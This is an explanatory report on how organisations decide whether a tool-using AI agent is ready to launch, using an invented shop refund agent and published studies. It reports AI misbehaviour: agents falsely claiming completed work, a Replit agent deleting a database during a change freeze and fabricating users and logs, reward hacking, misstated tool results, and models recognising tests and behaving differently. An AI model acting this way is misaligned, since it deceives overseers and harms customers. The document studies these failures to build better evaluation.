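# When an AI agent with tools is ready to launch, and why a partial test pass may not be enough

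## What is being launched, and what does a launch gate decide?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take several actions toward a goal, not just produce text. The model reads the request, calls a function, receives the result and continues from there until the task ends or a person steps in. These functions, called tools, may run a search, query a database, make a payment or execute a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system). Some tools only read information, while others change something outside the agent, which is called a side effect. Releasing an agent differs from releasing a chatbot because side effects may be impossible to undo. For example, a shop can correct a wrong answer on a web page but may never recover money sent to the wrong account.

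A launch gate is a decision point where an organisation checks that specified evidence meets set criteria before giving an agent more users or more powers. The evidence is often incomplete, because only some parts of the agent have run or because the whole agent has run only in a test environment. Somebody still has to decide whether to launch. How much a partial pass is worth depends first on exactly what the organisation is releasing.

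### The parts of an agent

The running example in this report is invented, including its figures. An online shop has built a customer-service agent that can read a ticket (a customer's written question or complaint), look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. The shop expects it to handle 2,000 tasks a day. A run is one attempt at one task, from the request to the final state of the order and the customer's account. Its trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results in that run.

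Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The shop's model is a specific version rented from a supplier. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails, such as a rule that a person must approve any refund above £50. The environment includes the order database, the mailbox and the live payment service. According to Anthropic, an agent's behaviour depends on all four, and an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool or a badly configured harness.

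The vocabulary is not settled. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, use "harness" for the infrastructure that runs the loop, passes on tool calls and manages what the model sees at each step. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, distinguishes the harness from the environment and from the platform, which is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent. Both works treat the model as one part among several.

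The parts other than the model also affect how well an agent performs. Liu recalls an early demonstration in which placing GPT-3.5 in a loop of repeated attempts raised its accuracy on a set of coding problems from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored without such a loop. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) similarly concludes from three current agent systems that comparable models in different harnesses make qualitatively different agents.

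*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists prompts, runtime images (packaged copies of the software as it will run), tools, permissions and approval policies among the parts of a release that an organisation must identify before it can decide what evidence warrants deployment. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, adds who owns the agent, who approved it, who watches it, who responds to an incident and how they roll the agent back. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software scores agents on such points, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but I think it holds. If the refund agent starts paying the wrong customers at two in the morning, the damage depends a good deal on whether an alert reaches someone who can switch off the refund tool.

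The shop launches a specific combination of model version, instructions, four tools with their permissions, monitoring and people on call.

### Changing a part after the test

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse, though the underlying model had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default for how much the model reasons before answering. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a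 user's request. The line limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail.

Anthropic had tested that last change for several weeks and found no regression. Later, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time using a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two model versions. They reverted the line on 20 April. A test result for the model alone would have been equally true before and after the change, so it would not have helped explain the complaints.

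Changing a prompt can sharply reduce how often a system complies with policy. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) built a release check for systems that route customer-support tickets, then removed key safety constraints to test whether the check would catch the change. On samples of 60 tickets, the share of responses that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points for customer-support tickets and by 93 for IT tickets, and the check rejected the altered version both times. Because Maiorano weakened the system deliberately, the size of these drops is little guide to the effect of everyday edits. But they show that a system's good behaviour can depend heavily on text that anyone with editing rights could quickly change.

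The parts also interact, so it is hard to predict the effect of changing one from tests of the others. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five settings of a coding agent on four scientific tasks, running each of 432 combinations five times per task. With more time, the two smaller models finished more runs but scored lower on average, while the largest model improved on both counts. In the main experiments, the information given to the agent mattered most, but when the researchers substituted Claude Sonnet 5, a model from another company, the time limit mattered most. These rankings may not hold for refunds, which are very different from astronomy and genomics. But a shop that tunes its instructions for one model and then switches supplier also has an agent whose behaviour it has not yet measured.

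This view could mean that testing never ends, since something changes every week. StickyMinds' *What QA Teams Should Test Before Trusting Tool-Calling AI Agents in Production*, by the performance engineer Vasuki Uday Kiran Vudathala, more or less accepts this. It treats every change to the model version, a tool's input format or the orchestration (the software that coordinates the steps) as a possible source of regressions, and advises rerunning the full set of test scenarios each time. That is expensive and seems excessive for a corrected spelling mistake in an email template. A more moderate position is that old results remain evidence about the old combination, and anyone who wants to reuse them for the new one should explain why the change does not matter. To do this, the organisation needs to know what changed. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes one tool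 that helps, AgentRiskBOM, which keeps a versioned description of an agent's permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies so that a reviewer can compare two releases.

### The four parts of a launch gate

A launch gate consists of a claim, the evidence that must support it, a person or body that decides, and a set of possible outcomes.

**The claim** has to name the combination and its use. "The agent works" is too vague for any test to support. The shop might instead claim that this version pays the right customer the right amount exactly once when handling refunds of up to £50 on English-language tickets, at 2,000 tasks a day. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that the claim also depends on what the testers hold fixed. Testing two models inside the same software shows the shop which model does better in that software. If the shop compares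 two complete agents, each with its own memory and instructions, it learns which agent does better but can't credit the difference to the model alone. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

**The evidence** can come from many sources and varies in strength. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence behind the launch of an update to GPT-4o, a model in the chatbot ChatGPT. The company used automated tests on fixed datasets, hands-on sessions by expert testers, safety evaluations, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one. The numbers looked good, but some of the testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, and the model turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and validating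 their doubts and anger. No test in the deployment process had tracked sycophancy, so the good scores were evidence only about other qualities. OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

**The person who decides** should be known before the results come in. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. When announcing this version, OpenAI said the group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. These arrangements date from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August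 2026 that the company was revising the framework. At the shop, the head of customer service might decide alone. Software can apply the criteria automatically, but a person has to choose them and answer for the result.

**The outcomes** number more than two. Published gates name them differently, and the matches below are approximate.

| Outcome | What it would mean for the refund agent | Nearest terms in published gates |
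|---|---|---|
| Release | All 2,000 daily tasks, with all four tools | "Ready" in Bousetouane |
| Limited launch | Fewer tickets, or drafted refunds that a clerk must approve | "Ready with caveats" in Bousetouane |
| Hold | No launch until somebody supplies the missing evidence or fixes the fault | "Not ready" and "blocked" in Bousetouane |
| Withdraw | The shop switches the agent off and staff take over the tickets | No separate term in Bousetouane |

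The gate in Maiorano's companion case study, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), has three possible outcomes: promote, hold and roll back. Hold means engineers examine a narrow failure by hand. Bousetouane uses "blocked" only for a hard block, in which a single finding stops release regardless of other scores. A gate's numerical thresholds are a separate matter from the outcomes it allows.

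Withdrawing an agent deserves more thought than withdrawing a chatbot. OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Friday, pushed a partial fix through the system prompt late on Sunday, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. If the shop's rollback took as long, the refund agent could work through another 2,000 tickets before it finished. Restoring the old version would not recover mistaken refunds or unsend emails. It would help the shop to have a switch that disables only the refund tool.

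### Staff, a limited group and the public

The same agent can pass through several gates, each giving more people access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems. During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitors behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse at scale.

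An internal launch can expand what an agent is able to do, even though it is often the safer choice for a chatbot. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reported from the same OpenAI post that staff can give an internally deployed model broader access to the internet, Slack messaging, code repositories and internal infrastructure. For a model with high cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's 2025 framework already required safeguards against misuse before the public got access, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company. Staff may also be using a different product from the one customers will get. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised that a larger share of its employees would use the exact public build.

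A limited launch comes between staff use and public release, with fewer users, fewer tools or tighter limits than the full product. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* cites one recommended order: replaying recorded cases, sandbox tests, a canary deployment (a release to a small share of real traffic), independent review, and wider release, with criteria for rolling back. For the shop, staff might first file test tickets themselves, and then the agent might take 50 real tickets a day. Testing with a small group helps only if someone measures the right thing, since the real users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic model.

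### Partial runtime evidence

Suppose that a week before launch, the shop's engineers report that the refund tool accepts valid requests, the permission rules load, and the logs arrive where they should, but that nobody has run the whole agent against the live payment service.

Each of the first three results comes from a component check, a test of one part of the agent. Runtime evidence is a record of what the assembled agent did while running. The shop has partial runtime evidence, which comes from running only some parts of the agent, or the whole agent under only some of its working conditions. If the engineers ran the complete agent against the payment supplier's test copy, which moves no money, they would learn much more, but the evidence would still be partial. "Partial runtime evidence" is a descriptive phrase, not an industry standard, so a reviewer who sees it in a launch file should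 ask which parts ran together and under what conditions.

Some bugs appear only under certain working conditions. The Claude Code bug of 26 March arose only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour, and according to Anthropic it got past code reviews, automated checks of individual parts and end-to-end tests. The refund agent could have similar faults. The payment service may time out after it has paid, and the agent may try again and pay twice. Or the agent may write "I have issued your refund" when no money has moved. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for checking the final state of the environment separately from the agent's statement about it. Both failures can happen even when requests are accepted, rules load and logs arrive.

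The engineers' report contains no failure either, and a hurried manager could read it as three passes out of three. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Under its rule, a system cannot be promoted when evidence is absent, and the result can only be "not evaluable" or "manual review". Under such a rule, the missing run against the payment service would go to a person as an open question.

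## What kinds of evidence can a release decision use?

To fill the gap in their report, the shop's engineers could read the settings again, test more parts, run the whole agent against simulated services, replay old tickets, or let the agent handle a few real refunds. After launch, the daily record of the agent's work becomes evidence for the next decision. The table orders these six kinds of evidence by how close they are to real use. The last column gives a made-up example of a claim that a good result would support.

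| Kind of evidence | What it exercises | What it leaves out | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of settings and permissions | Nothing runs; a person reads the configuration | Whether the software obeys the settings | "The rules require a clerk's approval for refunds above £50" |
| Component checks | One part at a time | How the parts work together, and what the model chooses to do | "The refund tool rejects a request with no order number" |
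| Whole agent with simulated tools | The model, its instructions and its sequence of tool calls | Faults of the real payment service, and real customers | "On 200 invented tickets, the agent requested the right refund" |
| Replay of recorded work | The agent's response to real past tickets | Customers' reactions to the new replies, and new kinds of ticket | "On tickets like last month's, we expect about 3 wrong refund requests per 1,000" |
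| Limited live use | The full combination, with real money and a few customers | Rare failures, full load, and customers outside the group | "At 50 tickets a day, every payment matched its order" |
| Record of full operation | Everything that came up in normal use | Situations that have not yet arisen, and later versions | "Last month this version paid twice in 4 of 60,000 tasks" |

Checking a system's settings can sometimes give stronger evidence than watching the agent in real use. Suppose the payment service itself refuses any refund above £50 that lacks a clerk's approval. If a reviewer confirms that setting and an engineer checks that the service enforces it, they have good grounds to claim that no ticket, including unforeseen ones, will lead to a refund above £50 without approval. A month of live use can't support such a broad claim, because it covers only the tickets that came in.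 But reading the settings won't show whether the agent picks the right order when a customer has three.

### Settings, parts and imitation tools

A settings review is useful only if the organisation knows which version the reviewer read. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a record stating which component may do which task, in what context and under which version of the policy. The record also names who is accountable, who can veto an action and how quickly a reviewer must respond. An approval covers only the versions of the rules, component, inputs and outputs that the reviewer saw. At the shop, a manager's approval of the refund rules would lapse as soon as somebody edited them. The proposal has no enforcement system yet, so it offers a sensible checklist for what a policy should contain but no evidence that such reviews prevent accidents.

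Checks on individual steps can be accurate without showing whether the whole task succeeded. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots, and added automatic checks on individual actions, such as whether the robot had grasped an object. The checks agreed with human judgements in 88.6% of 149 cases. Telling the agent about failed actions lowered the share of failed tasks that it declared complete, but only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% without improving task success. Issuing refunds is very different from controlling robots, but a correctly formatted refund request can likewise go to the wrong customer.

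Running the whole agent with simulated tools tests whether it chooses the right steps, provided the simulations behave like the real services. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared its simulations of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. It first restored the data that had existed before each interaction, so that a missing user account would not look like a fault in the simulation. A simpler simulation, built from the documentation alone, returned generic errors where the real server returned specific codes. This would matter to the shop, because a simulation that reports every failure as "error" would not show whether the agent pays twice after a timeout.

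Simulated customers cause a similar problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models playing customers with 451 real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The simulated customers made the tasks easier and inflated the agents' success rates. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, links this to simulators that are too polite and forgiving. It also cites a study of retail tasks in which simulators imitated some demographic and dialect groups better than others. The shop's score on simulated tickets is therefore probably somewhat too high, perhaps more so for some customers than others.

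### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

Most runs end with a message such as "I have issued your refund", but that message alone is not enough to count a run as a pass. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 32 public cases in which an agent or model wrongly claimed that its work was correct or complete. For 31 of them, they required a real and dated incident, a claim of success, known facts that contradicted the claim, and two independent sources. The other case, which they marked as disputed, concerned Amazon's coding agent Kiro and an outage that Amazon blamed on misconfigured access controls.

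The researchers classed 13 of the 32 cases as invented content, 8 as broken results, 5 as harmful side effects, 4 as partial work and 2 as reward hacking, where a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the job. In one incident, a coding agent from Replit deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs. The logs an agent writes can evidently be as unreliable as its closing message.

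For each case, Ng and colleagues also named the smallest piece of evidence that would have exposed the false claim. This was a citation lookup in 8 cases, a captured log in 8, a test run in 7, a person's approval in 5, a check of some outside system in 3 and a screenshot in 1. The audit can't show how often agents make false claims, because it gathered only cases that had gone wrong. Some of the cases involved chatbots that took no actions, such as an Air Canada assistant that invented a refund policy.

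*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives rates for tasks much like the shop's. Advani analysed 9,876 recorded runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which compares the final state of a database with the state the task required. Agents failed 895 of 4,029 retail runs, and in 47% of those failures, or about one retail run in ten, they told the customer that the job was done. Agents also said this in 45% of failed airline runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs. In the telecom tasks the simulated customer could check independently whether anything had changed, which may explain the difference, though Advani cautions that one such domain can't establish the cause.

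Coding agents' reports on their own work can also be unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions and found that 162 contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 45 failed runs, of which 35 ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent said it had verified every requirement. In three of these runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and attributed it to something outside its own work.

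Reports can also mislead by omission. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), researchers could recover 52.0% of the tested facts about the state of a task from the agents' reports, and 93.6% by asking the agents directly. But a supervisor has to know what to ask. For example, a refund report that leaves out a failed first attempt gives a clerk no reason to check for a double payment.

Many organisations would use a second language model to judge whether the first one succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five styles of prompt on τ²-bench. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of true successes from false ones. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as a sign of completion. Yang and colleagues had much better results with a detector that compares each claim in a report with the records of the work. It scored 93.06%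 on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points above the same model with a simple prompt. The two studies used different tasks, models and measures, so they don't settle how good AI judges are in general. The shop would need to test its own judge on runs whose outcomes it already knew.

### Independent confirmation

Ng and colleagues call evidence hard if a fixed procedure can accept or reject it using an outside reference, with no access to the agent's internal state. The value of soft evidence depends on the model having written something true. They propose "evidence-gated submission", in which the software around the agent does not mark a task complete until it has the required hard evidence. Of 12 public agent systems they examined, 11 captured tool output but only 2 documented such a gate.

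For the refund agent, a separate program could look up the order in the payment supplier's records after each run and check that exactly one payment of the right amount had reached the right account. The program needs its own read-only access to those records, and the agent must have no way to change the check's result.

The refund tool's reply is weaker evidence than such a check, even though the agent didn't write it. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers asked agents to return an item to Amazon and forged a reply that reported success. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, submitted the return, received the forged reply and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. A real payment service could cause the same mistake by accepting a request and then failing to complete it an hour later.

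The checking program can be wrong too. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends letting a check that the agent can't write to decide whether the work is complete, and adds that somebody must still measure how often the check accepts bad work. For example, a program that looks only for a payment of £30 would miss a second payment of £30. Checking after the event also doesn't recover any money. Ng and colleagues point out that preventing a harmful action requires a permission rule, a sandbox or a person's approval before the action happens.

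### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Invented tests depend on someone thinking of the right situations. Replay takes them from past use instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation, which works as follows:

1. The researchers take recent conversations with a model already in use, remove identifying details and pick user messages at random.
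2. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. The candidate model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, with fixed instructions, counts the familiar kinds.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same counting procedure to real conversations and compare the result with their forecast.

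In the paper's notation, X is the candidate, Y is the model already in use and c is a type of misbehaviour. The forecast, r_c(X → Y), is the share of X's replies to Y's old conversations that show c. It is meant to predict r_c(X), the share once X is in use.

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four launches in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so most of the results concern single replies in a chat.

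For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions in advance for 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content or conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing facts, misstating what a tool had returned and claiming to have finished work that was not done. The team filed its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the team made the final predictions without knowing the results. After looking, the researchers corrected two errors in the figures for the baselines, the simpler methods they were comparing with Deployment Simulation. Both corrections made the comparison less favourable to Deployment Simulation.

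In the most quoted result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 92% of cases, against 54% for OpenAI's existing test of challenging prompts, which uses real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues show in an appendix that these percentages are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. The 13 cases come from three launches and include only harmful-content behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The team had registered predictions for only one launch, GPT-5.4, and analysed the other two in retrospect. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Three of the older test's six misses among the 13 concerned extremist content, where its prompts had drawn no unsafe replies from any of the models and so could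 not indicate a change. The simulation looks better than the older test, but the number of cases is small.

OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 6.7. Some errors were roughly ten times larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool to do sums but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

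The method did much better on a behaviour closer to the shop's concerns, misstating or inventing tool results. GPT-5.2 had done this in 65.0 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198.2, and the real figure was 206.8. Assuming that the new model would behave like the old one would have missed this threefold rise.

Yet the data did not support the team's first registered hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast rates more accurately than simply reusing the previous model's rates. The simulation scored better on 11 of 20 behaviours but not on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the behaviours, and the simulation came closer on 8 of those. So when little changes, last month's failure rate may be as good a guide as a replay, but the shop can't know beforehand whether a new model will change little.

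OpenAI's summary says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The paper doesn't give that figure, but it similarly says that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. If each of the shop's tasks involved one message, a 1-in-200,000 failure would occur about every hundred days. The shop has far fewer records than OpenAI, so the lowest rate it could detect would be much higher. How much higher depends on the size of its sample.

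A company with no suitable records can use public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. They caution that public data would need to be tested separately for agents. The shop's old tickets, even those its clerks answered by hand, are probably a better starting point than public conversations.

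### Why tools make replay difficult

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation so far, which the researchers have. An agent's next step also depends on files, accounts and services that may have changed since. Suppose the shop replays a ticket from last Tuesday against today's order database. The database shows that a clerk has already refunded the customer, so the agent declines to pay, which is correct today but would have been wrong on Tuesday. Connecting the agent to the live payment service would be worse, because the test could refund real customers a second time.

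The same difficulty appears in the forecasts for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues looked for the source of their errors by having GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations and comparing the results with its real behaviour. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfectly simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a mismatch in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

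For agents, the researchers used another language model to imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and gave the imitating model four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result, including a dropped connection;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands;
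- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A separate model then saw one real and one simulated ending and had to pick the real one. The simulated ending fooled it 11.6% of the time with none of this help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded runs, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the real data.

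These results are encouraging for coding, but a refund agent is a harder case in some respects. The researchers used only runs for which they had the full state of the code. Anyone can restore an old copy of a code repository, but the shop can't restore its payment supplier's systems to an earlier state. The original run also helps less when the new agent takes a different path, for instance by searching for an order that the old one never looked up. And a simulated payment reply can look realistic but be wrong about whether the money would have moved.

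### Evaluation awareness

A test is also a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among each company's commercial models, the newest scored highest.

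A model that recognises a test can behave better or worse than it would in real use. It might follow the rules because somebody is checking, or break them because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A customer called "Test User", round prices and a payment service that never fails could easily reveal that the shop is simulated.

Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently, however. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance rates differed by more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models, and another in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a more worrying example. Training by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement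 may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. Evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt a good score, but it doesn't prove the score is wrong.

Replay helps because it uses conversations that really happened. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests. Reasoning about how an overseer might judge the answer appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones and 0.84% to 76% of test transcripts, depending on the group of tests.

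In that experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations, which may be less natural for it. Li and colleagues found that how much a transcript looked like a test depended on which model had written it, and that regenerating the last few messages did not remove the effect. Their finding concerns how models classify transcripts, so it doesn't show that a candidate would misbehave less during a replay. But if the shop is switching suppliers, it can't assume its replays will be as hard to recognise as OpenAI's were.

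### Live use

In limited live use, real customers write the tickets and the agent uses the real payment service, faults included, so nothing has to be simulated. Live use also exposes the agent to conditions that testers did not think to create, such as the idle sessions that triggered the Claude Code bug.

The limits on a trial affect what the shop can learn from it. If a clerk must approve every refund, the payments show how well the agent and the clerk work together. To learn how the agent would perform alone, the shop needs to record the agent's proposals before the clerk corrects them. A trial at 50 tickets a day also can't show whether the payment service can handle 2,000, and a two-week trial in March will miss the returns that arrive after Christmas.

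The record of full operation eventually covers all of this, but it goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the instructions and other adjustments may explain part of the variation. For the shop, a good record from the spring is weaker evidence about the autumn, even if the model is the same.

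The record also includes only the errors that the shop's checks find. Counting complaints would catch most of the refunds that never arrived, but few customers report being paid twice. The shop would have to compare its orders with the payment supplier's records to find double payments.

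## How do published gates turn evidence into a pass or a refusal?

The shop then has to turn several different results into one decision. Suppose the refund agent picks the right order on 94% of test tickets, resists 96% of attempts to trick it, and usually answers within ten seconds, but has never run against the live payment service. A gate could require a minimum on each measure, average the measures into one score, or list findings, any one of which blocks the launch. Most published gates combine these methods, and they differ most in how they treat a test that hasn't been run.

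### A minimum for each measure

Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, from March 2026, describes a gate for a marketing-analytics assistant that had not yet been released to customers. Whenever engineers merged a change into the main code, the software ran a set of test questions on the new build and computed five measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Minimum to promote | Rollback line | Range over 38 runs |
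|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tests completed without a fault and with a substantive answer | 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Research context | Research tests in which the assistant kept track of earlier turns | 90% | 63% | 100% every time |
| Latency | The time within which 95% of answers arrive | Under 15 seconds | Unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety | Safety tests passed, such as refusing a request for a secret key | 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
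| Evidence coverage | Answers that needed a source and cited one | 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

The gate promotes a build that meets all five minimums. It rejects a build outright, which is called a rollback, if any measure falls below 70% of its target. It holds all other builds.

The 70% rule doesn't work for latency, where lower is better. The paper's pseudocode uses the same comparison for every measure, so it would reject a build for low latency. It would promote none of the 38 published runs if applied literally. The real software evidently worked differently, but a team that copied the pseudocode would have to correct it before using it.

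Over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 runs, held none and rolled back the first two. In both, only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Maiorano then ran an ablation, recalculating the decisions with parts of the gate removed. Without evidence coverage, both rolled-back builds would have passed. Removing the safety measure changed no decisions, because every build scored at least 96% on it.

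One measure out of five therefore accounted for every refusal. That is a fair argument for using several measures, since nobody could have known beforehand which one would matter, but it is weaker evidence that the gate can tell good builds from bad ones. In the ablation, a severe failure is defined as a build that the full gate rolled back, so the full gate could not have missed one. The explanation of the 80% minimum for evidence also mentions the two rejected builds, which suggests that Maiorano had them in mind when setting it. Any cut-off between 50% and 86% would have separated the same two builds from the rest, so the exact figure hardly mattered. No promoted build led to a later rollback, but the same kind of test decided that too, and no customers were using the product.

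### What a 95% safety threshold lets through

Of the 36 promoted runs, 34 had a safety score below 100%. The two perfect scores came from cut-down suites of 13 questions. The gate worked as designed, since the threshold allows 5% for borderline cases. If a marketing assistant gives a slightly improper answer, somebody can usually correct it.

For the refund agent, the same 5% could include payments that the shop can't recover. With 40 safety tests, a 95% threshold allows two failures. One might be a rude reply and the other a refund to a stranger's account, but both count equally. The percentage doesn't predict daily losses, because safety tests are harder than ordinary tickets. But if 20 of the shop's 2,000 daily tickets were fraudulent and the agent resisted 95% of them, one would succeed each day on average.

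Raising the threshold to 99% would reduce the number of such payments without limiting their size. Treating irreversible outcomes separately makes more sense. The shop could stop the launch if money reaches the wrong account in any test, and have the payment service enforce the £50 limit. It could then keep the 95% threshold for failures that a clerk can fix the next morning.

### Why a build at 70% is held

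A build that passes 70% of its safety tests is well short of the 95% minimum but above the rollback line of 66.5%, so the gate holds it. The rationale is that a very low score means something is fundamentally broken, while a moderate shortfall may have a narrow cause that an engineer can find, such as a faulty test.

Neither outcome releases the build automatically, but only a held build goes to a person who may approve it, perhaps with a deadline that afternoon. Failing three safety tests in ten seems a lot to leave to that kind of approval.

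The problem comes from setting every rollback line at the same fraction of its target. For task success, the gate allows 20% of tests to fail and rolls back when more than 44% fail, just over twice as many. For safety, it allows 5% to fail and rolls back above 33.5%, nearly seven times as many. The stricter the minimum, the further a build can fall below it and still count as a marginal case. A gate for refunds could instead set the rollback line at a multiple of the allowed failure rate. If that multiple were two, any safety score below 90% would mean rejection.

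The first study had no held builds, so it can't show how well engineers handle them. Maiorano's *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), a follow-up on the same system, reports 29 holds and no rollbacks in 83 runs of an expanded gate. By then the latency limit had been raised from 15 to 25 seconds because the question bank had grown. A larger bank may well contain slower questions, but it doesn't make users more willing to wait. If the 15-second limit was right in March, someone should have to justify raising it.

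### What the gate's tests could not see

The March study also compared the gate with an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 60 individual answers, of which the gate had accepted 40 and rejected 20. The judge agreed with the gate on 38 answers (63.3%). It accepted 13 answers that the gate had rejected and rejected 9 that the gate had accepted.

That sounds moderate, but much of it could be luck. Two raters who accepted answers at random, one at the gate's rate and the other at the judge's, would agree 57.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement goes beyond this, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

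(63.3 − 57.8) / (100 − 57.8) = 0.13

The gate and the judge largely measured different things. Sixteen of the gate's 20 rejections were for slow answers, and the other four were for technical faults, such as sending the question to the wrong component. The judge was given only the text, which may not show either problem. The judge alone rejected nine answers, for invented product features, replies cut off in the middle, generic help text and the wrong language. Two people who rated the same answers also agreed little with the gate, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.00, compared with 0.36 between themselves.

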